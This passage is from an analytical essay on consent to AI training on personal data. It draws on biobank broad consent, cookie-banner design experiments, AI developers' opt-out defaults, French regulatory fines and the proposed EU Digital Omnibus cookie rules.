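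Pistilli and Trevelin illustrate this scope problem with the voice actor, and they think it is more than a drafting problem. They compare it with medical consent, where a patient agrees to a particular procedure with known risks, carried out by identifiable people within a set time. A generative model has no such limits. It can combine what it learned in endless ways, and developers keep retraining and adapting it, each time taking it further from anything the person had in mind. They argue that people cannot give informed consent to outputs that nobody can foresee.

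Some of their examples do not support this conclusion. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from social media and other sites to build a face-recognition tool, which police forces now use. Target, the US retailer, used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were probably pregnant. The people concerned could not have foreseen these uses, but the companies chose them and so could have foreseen them. The problem in both cases was a lack of disclosure, which each company could have fixed by describing its plan in a sentence and asking for consent.

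A general-purpose model is a harder case because the developer has not chosen most of its uses either. Customers build products on it that the developer never sees. The developer's own products can also behave unexpectedly. For example, OpenAI presumably did not plan for its agents to post users' images on outside websites.

Users are also poor at predicting what a model can infer from their words. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 US adults short comments and asked which of eight personal attributes, such as age, income or place of birth, a language model could infer from each. Participants did slightly better than chance. When they were told the attribute and asked to rewrite the comment to hide it, they succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT did better. This evidence is indirect, because the comments were synthetic and the experiment tested what a model can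 infer from text it is shown, not what it learns in training. Still, it suggests that people who know exactly what they wrote may not know what it reveals about them.

Still, people can consent to something without knowing all its results, as they do in drug trials. The GDPR requires a specific purpose, not a list of outputs. A woman can validly permit a newspaper to print her letter without knowing who will read it or what they will do with the idea. Most of what a model produces after training on her chats will likewise have nothing to do with her.

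A person asked for consent needs to know about two kinds of use. Some could affect her directly, as when a model repeats her words or imitates her voice. She might refuse to contribute to others, such as weapons or surveillance, however small her part. A developer can promise limits on both without predicting every output. A useful test of a stated purpose is whether a person can name something it rules out. "To improve our assistant's answers, and never to imitate you or to identify people in photographs" passes this test, but "to train AI models" rules out almost nothing.

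How long a company keeps the data also matters, because AI can change a lot in that time. ChatGPT did not exist in September 2020. A Claude user who allowed training in September 2025 agreed that Anthropic could keep those chats until 2030, and so perhaps use them to train models it had not yet designed.

### Broad consent in medical research

Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they began storing samples for future studies. A biobank collects blood, tissue and health records, but its staff cannot tell donors what scientists will want to investigate in twenty years. Asking every donor again for each study would be slow, and some donors would have moved or died. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, in which donors agree to a research programme with stated rules and let the people who run it choose the studies. UK Biobank enrolled about half a million adults this way.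 Under the GDPR's recitals, people can also consent to areas of scientific research, if the research meets recognised ethical standards.

This is the best reply to Pistilli and Trevelin, because it changes what the person has to understand. A donor cannot know which studies will use her blood, but she can know who decides, what they are not allowed to approve and how to withdraw. If she understands these things, she is informed about what she has agreed to.

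Critics of broad consent say that it is closer to trust than to consent. They have a point, since much of its justification comes from the accompanying rules, as much of the justification for Solove's "murky consent" comes from the accompanying duties. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether developers have similar rules.

A biobank's programme is limited, usually to health research. Using the samples to target advertising would fall outside that limit. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable limit, since the model's selling point is that customers can use it for almost anything.

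Independent review matters more. Before scientists can use the samples, a committee normally considers the proposal, and at least some of its members gain nothing by approving it. The donor relies on the committee's judgement in place of her own. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which models to train on which chats. The closest equivalent is probably the Irish regulator's review of Meta's plans, but nobody outside Meta has to approve each new use of what its models learned.

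Biobanks also control access. Researchers typically sign agreements not to identify donors, and a biobank can cut off those who break them. Developers that offer a model only through their own service can similarly ban certain uses and close accounts. Meta gave up much of this control over its Llama models by releasing their weights for anyone to download.

Biobank donors can usually find out which studies the biobank has approved, but no major AI developer appears to tell users which models it trained on their chats. Donors can also withdraw, and the biobank can then destroy their remaining samples and stop supplying them to new studies, although it cannot undo finished research. A developer can delete stored chats and leave them out of the next round of training, but the model already trained on them stays in use.

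Money doesn't seem to explain the difference, or at least not fully, though people sometimes attribute it to biobanks serving the public and AI companies serving their shareholders. Drug companies profit from biobank samples, and donors accept this when they think someone is controlling access to the samples.

Developers could copy most of these rules for chats. A company could invite users to join a training programme with a stated field, an outside committee and a public register of models. Users would have to opt in, because broad consent relaxes only how specific the agreement must be, and donors still have to actively enrol. Broad consent does not help with data scraped from the web, because the people described there never enrolled in anything.

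Voice actors have come closest to such an arrangement. Their American union, SAG-AFTRA, has signed agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let performers opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin question how much protection this gives. Still, the actors have a union that can negotiate when a company proposes an unforeseen use, while chatbot users have no one to negotiate for them.

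## What defaults and interface design do to choices

People who fully understand AI training can still have their data used for it without having decided to allow it. They may intend to refuse but never get round to it, or they may press the only button they can see. Because consent has to be free and expressed by an act, a developer's record of clicks and settings is good evidence of consent only if it reflects what people want.

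Cookie banners are the best place to test how defaults and design affect choices. Since 2018, visitors to European websites have repeatedly faced much the same question, and researchers have been able to vary the banner's design while keeping the question fixed. If visitors' answers reflected settled views on online tracking, moving a button or pre-ticking a box would have little effect on them.

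### Why people stay with the default

The simplest reason people keep default settings is effort. Changing a setting takes a little time, and the visitor came to do something else. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) asked visitors to a German shopping site why they had clicked its cookie notice or left it alone. Of the 61 respondents who had clicked, 44 said the notice annoyed them, and only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy.

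Inattention is another reason, since 20 of the 49 respondents who had not clicked on the notice had never noticed it. People may also read a preset option as advice, assuming the product's designers chose the setting that works best. Some think the product won't work otherwise, and 28 of 94 respondents expected the site to shut out visitors who decline cookies. Only 110 visitors completed the survey, so the exact shares mean little, but all of these reasons appeared in the responses.

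A user's reason for keeping a default setting affects how far it counts as consent. A user who never noticed the setting has made no decision, and one who couldn't be bothered to change it has perhaps made a weak one. A user who takes the default as advice has relied on the developer's judgement, much as a patient relies on a doctor's. But the doctor has a duty to the patient, whereas the developer gains if the user stays opted in.

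### Experiments with cookie banners

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues showed different notices to 82,890 visitors to a shopping site. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a checkbox beside each. The boxes started empty for one group and ticked for another. Among visitors who accepted everything or declined everything, two out of 1,239 (0.16%) accepted when the boxes started empty, compared with 83.55% of 1,380 when they started ticked.

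Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent banners, gave the researchers records of about three million decisions on 2,000 other websites. There, 5.6% accepted when no boxes were ticked by default and 98.8% when all of them were. This was not an experiment, since the websites had picked their own settings, but the similar pattern makes it unlikely that the German shop was unusual.

These percentages exclude the many visitors who ignored the notice. When they are included, around 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users who saw a list with pre-ticked boxes accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those who saw empty boxes.

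A simpler notice in the same experiment offered "Accept" and "Decline" as equally prominent buttons, and more visitors accepted than declined, which counts against the conclusion that almost nobody wants cookies. Depending on the layout, nearly everyone who answered agreed, most did, or almost no one did. The notice with two equal buttons probably best reflects what visitors wanted, because neither answer took more work. A visitor may be willing to accept cookies despite leaving a checkbox empty, or reluctant despite a ticked one.

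Few websites now offer only ticked boxes with no way to refuse, but many put the option to refuse somewhere less convenient. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their ordinary browsing. Each participant saw eight designs, four times each. When the researchers moved "Reject all" from the first page to a later one, acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants stayed on the first page in 93% of their interactions, and they chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers.

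Afterwards, the researchers showed participants a chart of their answers and asked whether these matched their ideal preferences. Eleven disagreed at least somewhat, and they most often blamed the interface. Some felt that a pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on its second page.

This sample was small and consisted mostly of young people with degrees, many recruited through a computer science mailing list. They would probably cope with pop-ups better than most people. The size of the effect also fits *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, which puts the effect of removing the refusal button from the first page at 20 to 30 points and finds that many changes of wording have no effect.

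The designs in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment were common. The researchers also collected consent pop-ups from 680 popular UK websites and checked whether each one required a clear act to agree, made refusing as easy as accepting, and left optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests, and half had no "Reject all" button.

*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with a much larger sample. At the request of the French data protection authority, the researchers had 3,947 adults in France visit three invented shopping sites, supposedly for market research. On the first two sites, each participant saw one of six banners with the same main text. All but one of the banners let visitors refuse on the first page, and they differed mostly in the colour and wording of their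 buttons.

In one study, changing a banner's buttons from "Accept all" and "Decline all" to "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" tripled the share of people declining. The new wording is accurate, though it also pushes people towards refusing, and a defender of ordinary banners could call that manipulation. If a short, accurate statement of the consequences changes so many answers, many people who pressed "Accept all" were probably not thinking about those consequences. In the same study, 48% of participants said they were not ready to share their data.

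On the third site everyone saw the same neutral banner, but the design they had seen earlier still affected their answer. People's answers to a fair banner may therefore reflect habits they picked up from unfair ones. This would explain a result in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021). In the first experiment, with 228 people, most agreed to every request whether or not the design steered them. If they had already learned to press "Accept", hiding the other button would make little difference. In the second, with 255 people, the researchers reversed the same tricks to favour refusal. Bielova and colleagues report that 94% agreed in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

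In the newest and most realistic experiment, *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin recruited US consumers to install an extension that, for a week, replaced the cookie banners on websites they visited and carried out their choices where it could. With a neutral banner, 61% accepted all cookies during ordinary browsing and 65% did on sites the researchers assigned. Hiding the reject button lowered refusals by 9.4 percentage points in ordinary browsing and 17.8 points on the assigned sites. Greying out the alternatives to "Accept" raised acceptance by less than two points.

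People who let researchers watch their browsing may care less about tracking than others do. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the same paper, partly addresses this with a follow-up survey in which separate American and European samples expressed similar attitudes.

The experiments show that what people must do to refuse matters more than how the buttons look. Button colour has a small or inconsistent effect. Putting refusal behind an extra click changes roughly 10% to 25% of answers, and pre-ticked boxes can reverse the result. AI training settings mostly work like pre-ticked boxes, because users are included by default and must go to a setting to opt out.

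### What visitors do when nobody is studying them

Most people give no answer to consent banners. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 industry study of a banner that let visitors accept, reject, close it or open detailed settings. About 68% ignored or closed it, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the settings. Bećirović and colleagues warn that the study was not peer reviewed, but the large share who gave no answer fits with what Utz and colleagues saw.

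A website with these figures could truthfully report that 83% of visitors who answered said yes (25.4 out of 30.7), or that about a quarter of all visitors did. The percentages differ because most visitors didn't answer, and whoever sets the default decides how to count those visitors.

Surveys don't reliably show how people behave either. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by Bitkom, a German industry association, 33% said they customised their cookie choices, more than eighty times the share who opened the settings in the industry study. The two groups differ, but surely not enough to explain the gap.

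Farronato and colleagues found that closing the cookie banner was the second most common response in everyday browsing, after accepting. Of their participants, 52.2% thought that closing it rejects cookies, but on most US websites it accepts them. Many people who seem not to have made a choice therefore believe they have refused cookies.

### How AI developers put the question

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed the training settings of four chatbot developers in autumn 2025. The table shows the settings they found for consumer accounts, with Meta's European arrangement added for comparison. Menus change often, but Barrett reported that training by default was still the norm in 2026.

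| Service | If the user does nothing | How the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free and Plus | OpenAI may train on chats | A switch in settings, a separate privacy website, or a temporary chat each time |
| Claude, free and paid consumer plans | Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions | An opt-out setting |
| Gemini | Google collects adults' chats and uploads | A control on a separate Google activity page |
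| Grok | xAI may train on X posts and Grok chats | A setting under four levels of menu in X |
| Facebook and Instagram in the EU | Meta trains on adults' public posts and questions to its chatbot | An objection form |

X users take five steps to refuse Grok's use of their data: they open the settings, "Privacy and Safety", "Data sharing and personalization" and "Grok", and then change the setting. In Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' copy of ChatGPT's 2024 interface, using the switch took about three clicks, on the profile icon, the data tab and the switch itself. Mireshghallah and Li call the opt-out systems deliberately complex, but the number of menus doesn't prove intent. Three clicks are easy for someone who knows where to go, but nothing in an ordinary conversation directs users to the switch, and the students who used the copy left it unchanged until a shortcut appeared.

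Wording can also make people less likely to refuse. ChatGPT labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing sound a little selfish. Meta's 2025 email to Facebook users had the subject line "Learn how we'll use your information as we improve AI at ...", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Someone skimming their inbox probably wouldn't guess that the email concerned their old posts, or that they could object.

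Anthropic's 2025 policy change was close to a natural experiment on defaults, because the product and its users stayed the same. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train on a conversation unless the user explicitly reported it to the company. The new terms gave users until 28 September to opt out, after which Anthropic would use the conversations of those who had not. A large number of people could therefore go from excluded to included without changing their opinion of AI training. Announcing the change and setting a deadline made this a better opt-out than altering a clause in the privacy policy and waiting, but users who took no notice still made no choice.

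Even when a user has switched training off, both OpenAI and Anthropic may train on a conversation if the user rates a reply in it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's terms extend this to "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". Anthropic may keep rated conversations for up to ten years.

Treating a rating as permission to train on the conversation is not outrageous, since someone who rates an answer presumably expects the company to learn from the rating. But a user who has opted out of training in the settings and later taps a thumb under a good recipe probably doesn't think she has reversed her decision, or that the tap covers everything she typed above it. Like Planet49's lottery entrants, she pressed a button for one purpose and the company counted it towards another. A one-line question beside the thumb would solve the problem.

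### Who stays in when few people object

In June 2025, shortly after Meta began training on Europeans' data, the privacy campaign group noyb paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Seven percent wanted Meta to use their data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women) (noyb, 2025), while 66% opposed it and 27% were indifferent (PPC Land).

Meta's notices had reached fewer than half of the respondents in any way they could remember. About 39% of Facebook users recalled the email and 40% of Instagram users the notification in the app. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta informing them at all. Many had heard of the plan from the news instead, but 27% had not heard of it from anyone. (This 27% and the 27% who were indifferent are answers to separate questions.)

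noyb was threatening to sue Meta at the time and had an interest in the result. Its press release also stretches the data, claiming that 68.5 million Europeans never heard of the plan. That is 25% of Meta's 274 million EU users, not 27%, and it assumes that users in Portugal or Poland are as well informed as those in Germany. "Want" is a demanding word too, since people may tolerate something they would not say they want. Most of Malki and colleagues' UK respondents were fairly relaxed about training, and although they answered a different question about a different kind of service, the contrast is a warning against treating 66% as a fixed fact about the public.

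Still, the survey distinguishes people who oppose training from those who are indifferent, which a count of objections cannot do. Suppose 1,000 users hold the views Gallup found, so that 660 oppose training, and 5% of the 1,000 file an objection, all of them opponents. Then 50 of the 660 opponents, about one in thirteen, would have opted out. The 5% is an assumption, a little below the share of Malki and colleagues' respondents who had opted out of chatbot training.

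The last column of the table shows the same people under an opt-in rule. The assumption is that those who want their data used for training are as slow to act as those who oppose it, so one in thirteen of them opts in.

| View of training | Users | Included under opt-out | Included under opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want it | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| Indifferent | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| Opposed | 660 | 610 | 0 |
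| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 5 |

Under opt-out, Meta would train on the data of 610 people who oppose it and 270 who are indifferent. The indifferent people have not consented, but they have little to complain about. The opponents, who make up 64% of everyone included, do have grounds for complaint. Under opt-in, the data of 65 willing people would go unused.

The result would hold even if the true share of opponents were half of noyb's figure. If 330 in 1,000 people were opposed and 50 of them objected, 280 would still be included against their wishes, four times the number who want training. Better forms would not be enough. If the 27% who had never heard of the plan were spread evenly across the three groups, about 178 of noyb's 660 opponents would not know there was anything to object to, and they would remain in the data even if every other opponent objected.

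The table also shows why developers resist opt-in. Five users in a thousand provide very little data, and so few opt in more because of inertia than unwillingness. Switching from opt-out to opt-in would replace a large error in the developer's favour with a smaller one against it. Asking every user directly would reduce both errors.

### Paying to refuse

A choice can also fail to be free because one option costs too much. Some websites let visitors refuse tracking only if they pay, an arrangement often called consent-or-pay. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) gives two examples. The German site Hörzu asked for €4 from visitors who did not want up to 207 third parties profiling them, and the Spanish news site El Confidencial asked for €36.

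Singh and colleagues consider this a potential violation of the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given. In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, however, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) classify it as probably compliant, because most national authorities, including the French one, allow it if the price is fair.

Publishers have a reasonable case for charging readers who refuse tracking. Journalism costs money, tracked advertising brings in more than untracked, and a reader who provides neither money nor data leaves others to cover the bill. A person can surely make such a trade freely, as people do with supermarket loyalty cards. Part of the problem is scale, as it was with reading privacy policies. Farronato and colleagues' participants came across 53 websites in a week. If each charged €4, refusing tracking on all of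 them would cost €212, and hardly anyone would pay that, however much they disliked tracking.

Consent means less when people depend on the service. A reader who dislikes one newspaper's terms can read another, but a woman whose relatives, school parents' group and choir all organise on Facebook can't move them elsewhere. If Meta charged her to keep her posts out of AI training, her consent to the training would mostly reflect how much she needs Facebook.

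Chatbot companies have largely avoided explicitly charging users to keep their data out of training. Mireshghallah and Li write that people who cannot afford premium subscriptions must accept training to get access, and they point to users in poorer countries who rely on free chatbots for translation. This seems overstated for ChatGPT and Claude, based on Mireshghallah and Li's own account of the settings. Free users can switch training off, and ChatGPT Plus subscribers start with the same default as free users.

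Companies can require people to give up features in order to opt out. Opting out of training in ChatGPT's settings once meant losing chat history, which was a real loss for anyone who used old conversations as a notebook. OpenAI showed that this link was unnecessary when it separated the two controls in 2024.

If a developer did start selling a training-free version, a sensible test would be whether the price matched what the developer loses by not training on that user's conversations. One person's conversations add very little to a model trained on those of hundreds of millions of people, so the fair price for withholding them ought to be small. The developer could charge much more only because the user depends on the product.

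### Whether people who do nothing mind

Defenders of opt-out often say that people who do nothing do not mind. They can add that surveys are weak evidence of opposition, because telling Gallup that one opposes AI training takes no effort, and that anyone unwilling to fill out a short form cannot be strongly opposed.

Many people probably would agree to AI training on their data if asked, since more than 60% of Farronato and colleagues' participants accepted cookies on a banner that didn't steer them. Some of the 66% who opposed Meta's plan surely forgot about it soon afterwards.

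But the argument works only for people who knew they had a choice, understood what doing nothing would lead to, and could refuse without much effort or sacrifice. The 27% who had not heard of Meta's plan didn't know they had a choice, and people who close a cookie banner thinking they have rejected cookies misunderstand what doing nothing leads to. Even for those who meet all three conditions, inaction is a poor measure of how much they care. A single refusal has no visible effect on the model, so a person can object strongly to what a company is doing and still see little point in filling in its form. For similar reasons, many people who care about elections don't vote.

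A better defence of opt-out comes from economics. Farronato and colleagues estimated what different cookie banner rules would be worth to consumers, counting the time people spend on banners and the mistakes they make. Among rules that require a decision on each website, the best one showed all the options openly and treated a closed banner as acceptance. Most people accept cookies, so this default gives the majority what they want with less effort. A single browser-level choice for all sites did better still, and 62.4% of participants preferred that kind of control.

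The calculation left out any effect that one person's data has on other people, which matters more for AI training than for cookies. Even without those effects, it doesn't favour developers. In the later version, Lin's general rule is to set the default to what the majority prefers. That means accepting cookies by default but, if the Gallup survey is even roughly right, leaving people out of Meta's training unless they ask to be included.

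Developers whose services have accounts don't have to guess what most users prefer, because they can ask. They can show each user two equally prominent buttons, explain in a sentence what each does, and treat a closed window as a refusal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could all do this the next time someone logs in. Some people would press "Allow" out of habit, as Graßl and colleagues' participants did, but a habit is less likely to form when the question comes once a year than when it comes with every web page.

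## What enforcement has changed in consent interfaces

AI developers benefit from low opt-out rates, so few will offer equally prominent buttons for accepting and refusing unless required to. European regulators have been trying to make websites do this for cookies since the GDPR took effect in 2018, so cookie banners are the longest-running test available of whether regulators can make companies present consent choices fairly.

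### How researchers check thousands of banners

People label consent banners accurately but slowly. Grossman and colleagues took screenshots of 2,579 websites in December 2024 and labelled each one by hand twice. Larger studies use a crawler, a program that opens web pages as a browser would and inspects them automatically.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used a crawler that searches a page's code for anything that looks like a banner. A language model checks that the text is about cookies, and a second model sorts the buttons into "accept", "reject" and "settings". The crawler records a violation if the site sets advertising or analytics cookies and the banner offers no way to refuse them.

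When this tool reports a missing reject button, it is right 91.5% of the time, but it finds only 65.2% of the banners that lack one. In a sample with 1,000 such banners, it would miss 348 and wrongly flag about 61 banners that have a reject button. Its reports of violations are therefore fairly reliable, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of compliance.

A tool that only reads the banner also cannot detect whether "Reject" has any effect. Singh and colleagues built one that presses the buttons and compares the cookies present on arrival and after accepting, refusing or closing the banner. Across 14,000 websites, they found that sites often set cookies before visitors had answered or after they had refused.

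### Six years of archived banners

Dimova and colleagues used two public archives to reconstruct past versions of websites. One supplied regular copies of web pages, and the other, the Wayback Machine, filled in missing parts so that a browser could load each page. The researchers checked 11,364 sites at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. They sampled up to 500 sites with national addresses, such as those ending in .fr, from each of 30 countries (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

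The tool found a banner on 4,060 of these sites in September 2024, but the researchers measured compliance only on the 2,479 that had shown one throughout the six years. Among these, the number where the tool found both "accept" and "reject" options rose from 73 (2.94%) to 760 (30.66%), which left about seven in ten with no such choice detected.

The trend is more certain than the share of sites with banners. In a manual check of 500 sites, the method had caught only 53.2% of the banners, partly because archives lose some of the code that loads them. The archive also visited sites from American addresses, and some European sites don't show banners to American visitors. The missed banners came from many suppliers, so counting them probably wouldn't reverse the trend.

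The test is also lenient because it counts a reject option anywhere in the banner, including on a second page. Nouwens and colleagues' experiment showed that few people get that far, so some of the 760 sites may still steer visitors strongly toward accepting.

A 2024 study by Bouhoula and colleagues found that 72.2% of websites broke at least one GDPR requirement, according to Dimova and colleagues, who adapted the study's tool. This figure covers several rules, so a site with a reject button can still fail, for example by ignoring the refusal. Grossman and colleagues labeled sites by hand and found that 45% of the relevant ones were fully compliant, a higher share than the 72.2% figure implies. Their sample also differed, since it included many popular sites from outside Europe.

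Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model that predicts which parts of an image attract attention, and found that even among the compliant banners, 38% drew the eye to "accept". But in the experiments on banner design, hiding the reject button had a much larger effect than the look of the buttons. Visitors therefore benefit when a site adds a reject button, even a dull one that still steers them weakly toward accepting.

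### The French fines

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published its revised cookie guidelines in October 2020 and gave businesses until the end of March 2021 to comply (Hunton, *CNIL fines big tech companies 210 million euros for cookie violations*). It also sent formal notices to more than 90 organisations (Data Protection Report, *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies*, 2022).

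At the end of December 2021, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors to google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com could not refuse cookies as easily as they could accept them. DLA Piper's *France cookies new record sanctions for tech giants* (2022) reports that the companies had three months to fix this or pay €100,000 for each day of delay.

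To refuse consent on Google's sites, visitors had to press "personalize" and go through a second window. According to SCL's *French data protection regulator fines Google and Facebook*, the CNIL reasoned that people online expect to reach a page quickly, so making refusal slower pushes them towards consent. It also cited research showing that 93% of users never go past the first window, according to JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022). Nouwens and colleagues had reported the same percentage from an experiment with 40 participants. If the CNIL was citing that experiment, it relied on a very small sample, although the larger studies since then support its reasoning.

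Google announced a new banner for the whole EU in April 2022, and Meta made similar changes outside France. Other French sites also changed their banners. Dimova and colleagues count 16.08% more compliant sites by March 2022 and another 21.69% by September. They saw no comparable jump after the CNIL issued its recommendation or after the grace period ended. The French sample has only 81 sites, but this timing is the best evidence that fines changed banners where advice alone had not.

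Fines have not stopped companies from breaking the rules again. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reports that Google had already received a €100 million fine over similar practices in December 2020. In September 2025, the CNIL fined Google another €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, in both cases at least partly for setting cookies without valid consent.

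In the latest case, the CNIL inspected the shopping app of the French retailer Fnac in March 2024 after a complaint from noyb. CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* describes a tracker that collected users' browsing history without their consent, both to recommend products and to train the recommendation algorithm. The app had 37,400 users a day and kept sending data after they refused (Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*). The CNIL fined Fnac €7 million in October 2026, more than two and a half years after the inspection. Fnac now has a month to comply or face a penalty of €10,000 a day.

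### Why some countries did better

Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries, using a public wiki of regulators' decisions to count cookie cases and fines. The table shows six of these countries, with the 2024 percentages converted back into numbers of sites.

| Country | Cookie cases | Fines | Published guidance | Sites with a reject option, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None recorded | Yes | 40 of 66 (61%) |
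| Spain | 74 | €37 million | Yes | 64 of 148 (43%) |
| Slovakia | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | 53 of 124 (43%) |
| France | 43 | €645 million | Yes | 34 of 81 (42%) |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | None recorded | 33 of 163 (20%) |
| Lithuania | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | 13 of 92 (14%) |

Average compliance over the six years was higher in countries whose regulators took more cases (a correlation of 0.42), and the link with published guidance was stronger (0.62). These factors account for about 18% and 38% of the variation between countries, respectively. Neither correlation shows that regulators caused the difference, because a country that cares about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website owners. Denmark had the highest compliance without a recorded fine, and Slovakia matched France with no recorded regulatory activity. Slovak sites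 may have been copying what foreign regulators demanded, which Dimova and colleagues call a spillover effect.

One of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL, and the study reports favorable results for the CNIL's fines. It also reports that the CNIL's recommendation had no visible effect, so its findings do not all favor the regulator.

The companies that supply ready-made banners might have fixed the problem faster than any regulator, because a supplier that made a reject button compulsory could have changed thousands of sites at once. None of the major suppliers did so. Dimova and colleagues identified 18 suppliers, and the share of sites using one rose from 11.6% to 40.29% over the six years. In 2024, the tool detected a reject option on 55.16% of sites using Cookiebot, 49.19% of those using OneTrust, and 13.39% of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent, compared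 with 26.69% of sites with homemade banners.

Compliance rose in much the same way on sites with and without a banner supplier, so the researchers credit the website owners. A campaign by noyb supports this view. In May 2021 noyb complained to the owners of about 500 sites that used OneTrust, and by August 42% had fixed at least some of the problems. But the researchers' conclusion that suppliers matter little seems slightly too strong. Sites using Cookiebot were twice as likely to let visitors refuse as sites with homemade banners, and the data cannot show whether this is because of Cookiebot's default settings or because careful owners choose Cookiebot.

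Suppliers of consent banners have little reason to encourage refusal, since their customers are websites that want visitors to accept. Some sell "consent optimization", testing which version of a banner gets the most visitors to agree.

### One-click refusal and the missing browser signal

The EU may soon add a reject button requirement to its cookie law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on the data part on 21 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Under that position, websites would have to let visitors refuse with one click and, after a refusal, wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. They would no longer need consent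 for six purposes, including counting their own visitors and measuring advertisements matched only to the page on screen.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Once the law takes effect, member states would have 24 months to adopt the cookie rules, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. Websites are therefore unlikely to have to follow them before 2029.

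The waiting period matters because websites have no reason to ask again after a "yes", so repeated requests wear down only the people who refuse. Suppose that someone who doesn't want tracking presses "accept" by mistake or out of impatience one time in ten. A site that asks every four months gets three attempts a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The six-month wait that the Commission proposed would reduce this to 19%. Germany considered three months enough, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

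More ambitiously, the Commission had also proposed letting people set their choice once in their browser and requiring websites to obey the signal. The Council deleted this proposal, and marketing associations welcomed the deletion. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) argues that the proposal would have handed power to "a handful of gatekeeper browsers".

The worry that browser makers would become gatekeepers of consent is fair, since whoever words the browser's question influences the answer for the whole web. But PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that the browser signal was dropped after lobbying by Google, which makes the most widely used browser and would have been the biggest gatekeeper. Google earns most of its money from advertising, which probably explains its position better than concern about gatekeepers does.

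In September 2026, 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers to keep the Commission's cookie proposal (Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*). Dimova and colleagues also favour a browser signal. One-click refusal makes each banner fairer, but visitors must still answer a banner on every site, and only the signal would have reduced those requests to one.

### What carries over to AI training

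The rule that refusing must be as easy as accepting would be simpler to enforce against AI developers than against websites. There are millions of websites but only a handful of big chatbots, so a regulator could quickly inspect all the chatbots' settings pages. Google's 2022 redesign of its cookie banner also shows that a decision against one company can change the consent prompt that people see across the EU.

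However, the cookie rule works because the law requires consent for tracking cookies. A developer that relies on legitimate interest does not ask for consent, so a rule about equal accept and reject buttons does not apply. Regulators can demand an easy objection form instead, but the data of people who do nothing would still be included.

Checking whether a refusal works is also harder for AI training than for cookies. Cookies sit on the visitor's own device, so Singh and colleagues could press "Reject" and see what happened. Training takes place on the developer's servers, where outsiders who opt out cannot see whether their chats are kept out of the next model. A regulator with inspection powers could check the developer's records, but an investigation as slow as Fnac's would leave time for the developer to train several more models. Models already trained also remain in use after a fine,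 whereas a company can stop placing a cookie the day it is fined.

Better buttons also don't help people understand what they are agreeing to. Of all these tools, the one by Singh and colleagues comes closest to testing understanding, but it only checks whether a banner's first page contains any of 12 phrases that define cookies, such as "cookies are small text files". A site passes even if nobody reads the phrase. An equivalent test for AI developers might search their notices for "train our models". Many developers would pass, including some whose users mistakenly believe that deleting a chat removes it from the model.

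Regulators could test understanding directly by requiring a large developer to quiz a random sample of its users each year and publish the scores. The quiz could be short, like the one Ma and colleagues gave parents. Other users would see no extra pop-ups, and the regulator would learn whether the notice had informed people, which it cannot learn by counting buttons.

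## Scraped data, third parties and website opt-outs

Quizzes, reject buttons and fines help only people who are asked for consent. Developers never ask most of the people whose data they scrape from the web, and others are not asked because a friend, relative or colleague answered for them.

### Why a scraper cannot ask

To get Ana Petrov's permission before training on the sentence about her teaching chemistry in Leeds, a developer would have to notice that the sentence describes a living person, work out which Ana Petrov it means, find a way to contact her, wait for an answer, and apply that answer to every other page that mentions her. To identify and contact her, the developer would need to collect more information about her than the page contained. Doing this for everyone would produce a contact directory of most people on the web, which would arguably invade their privacy more than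 the training.

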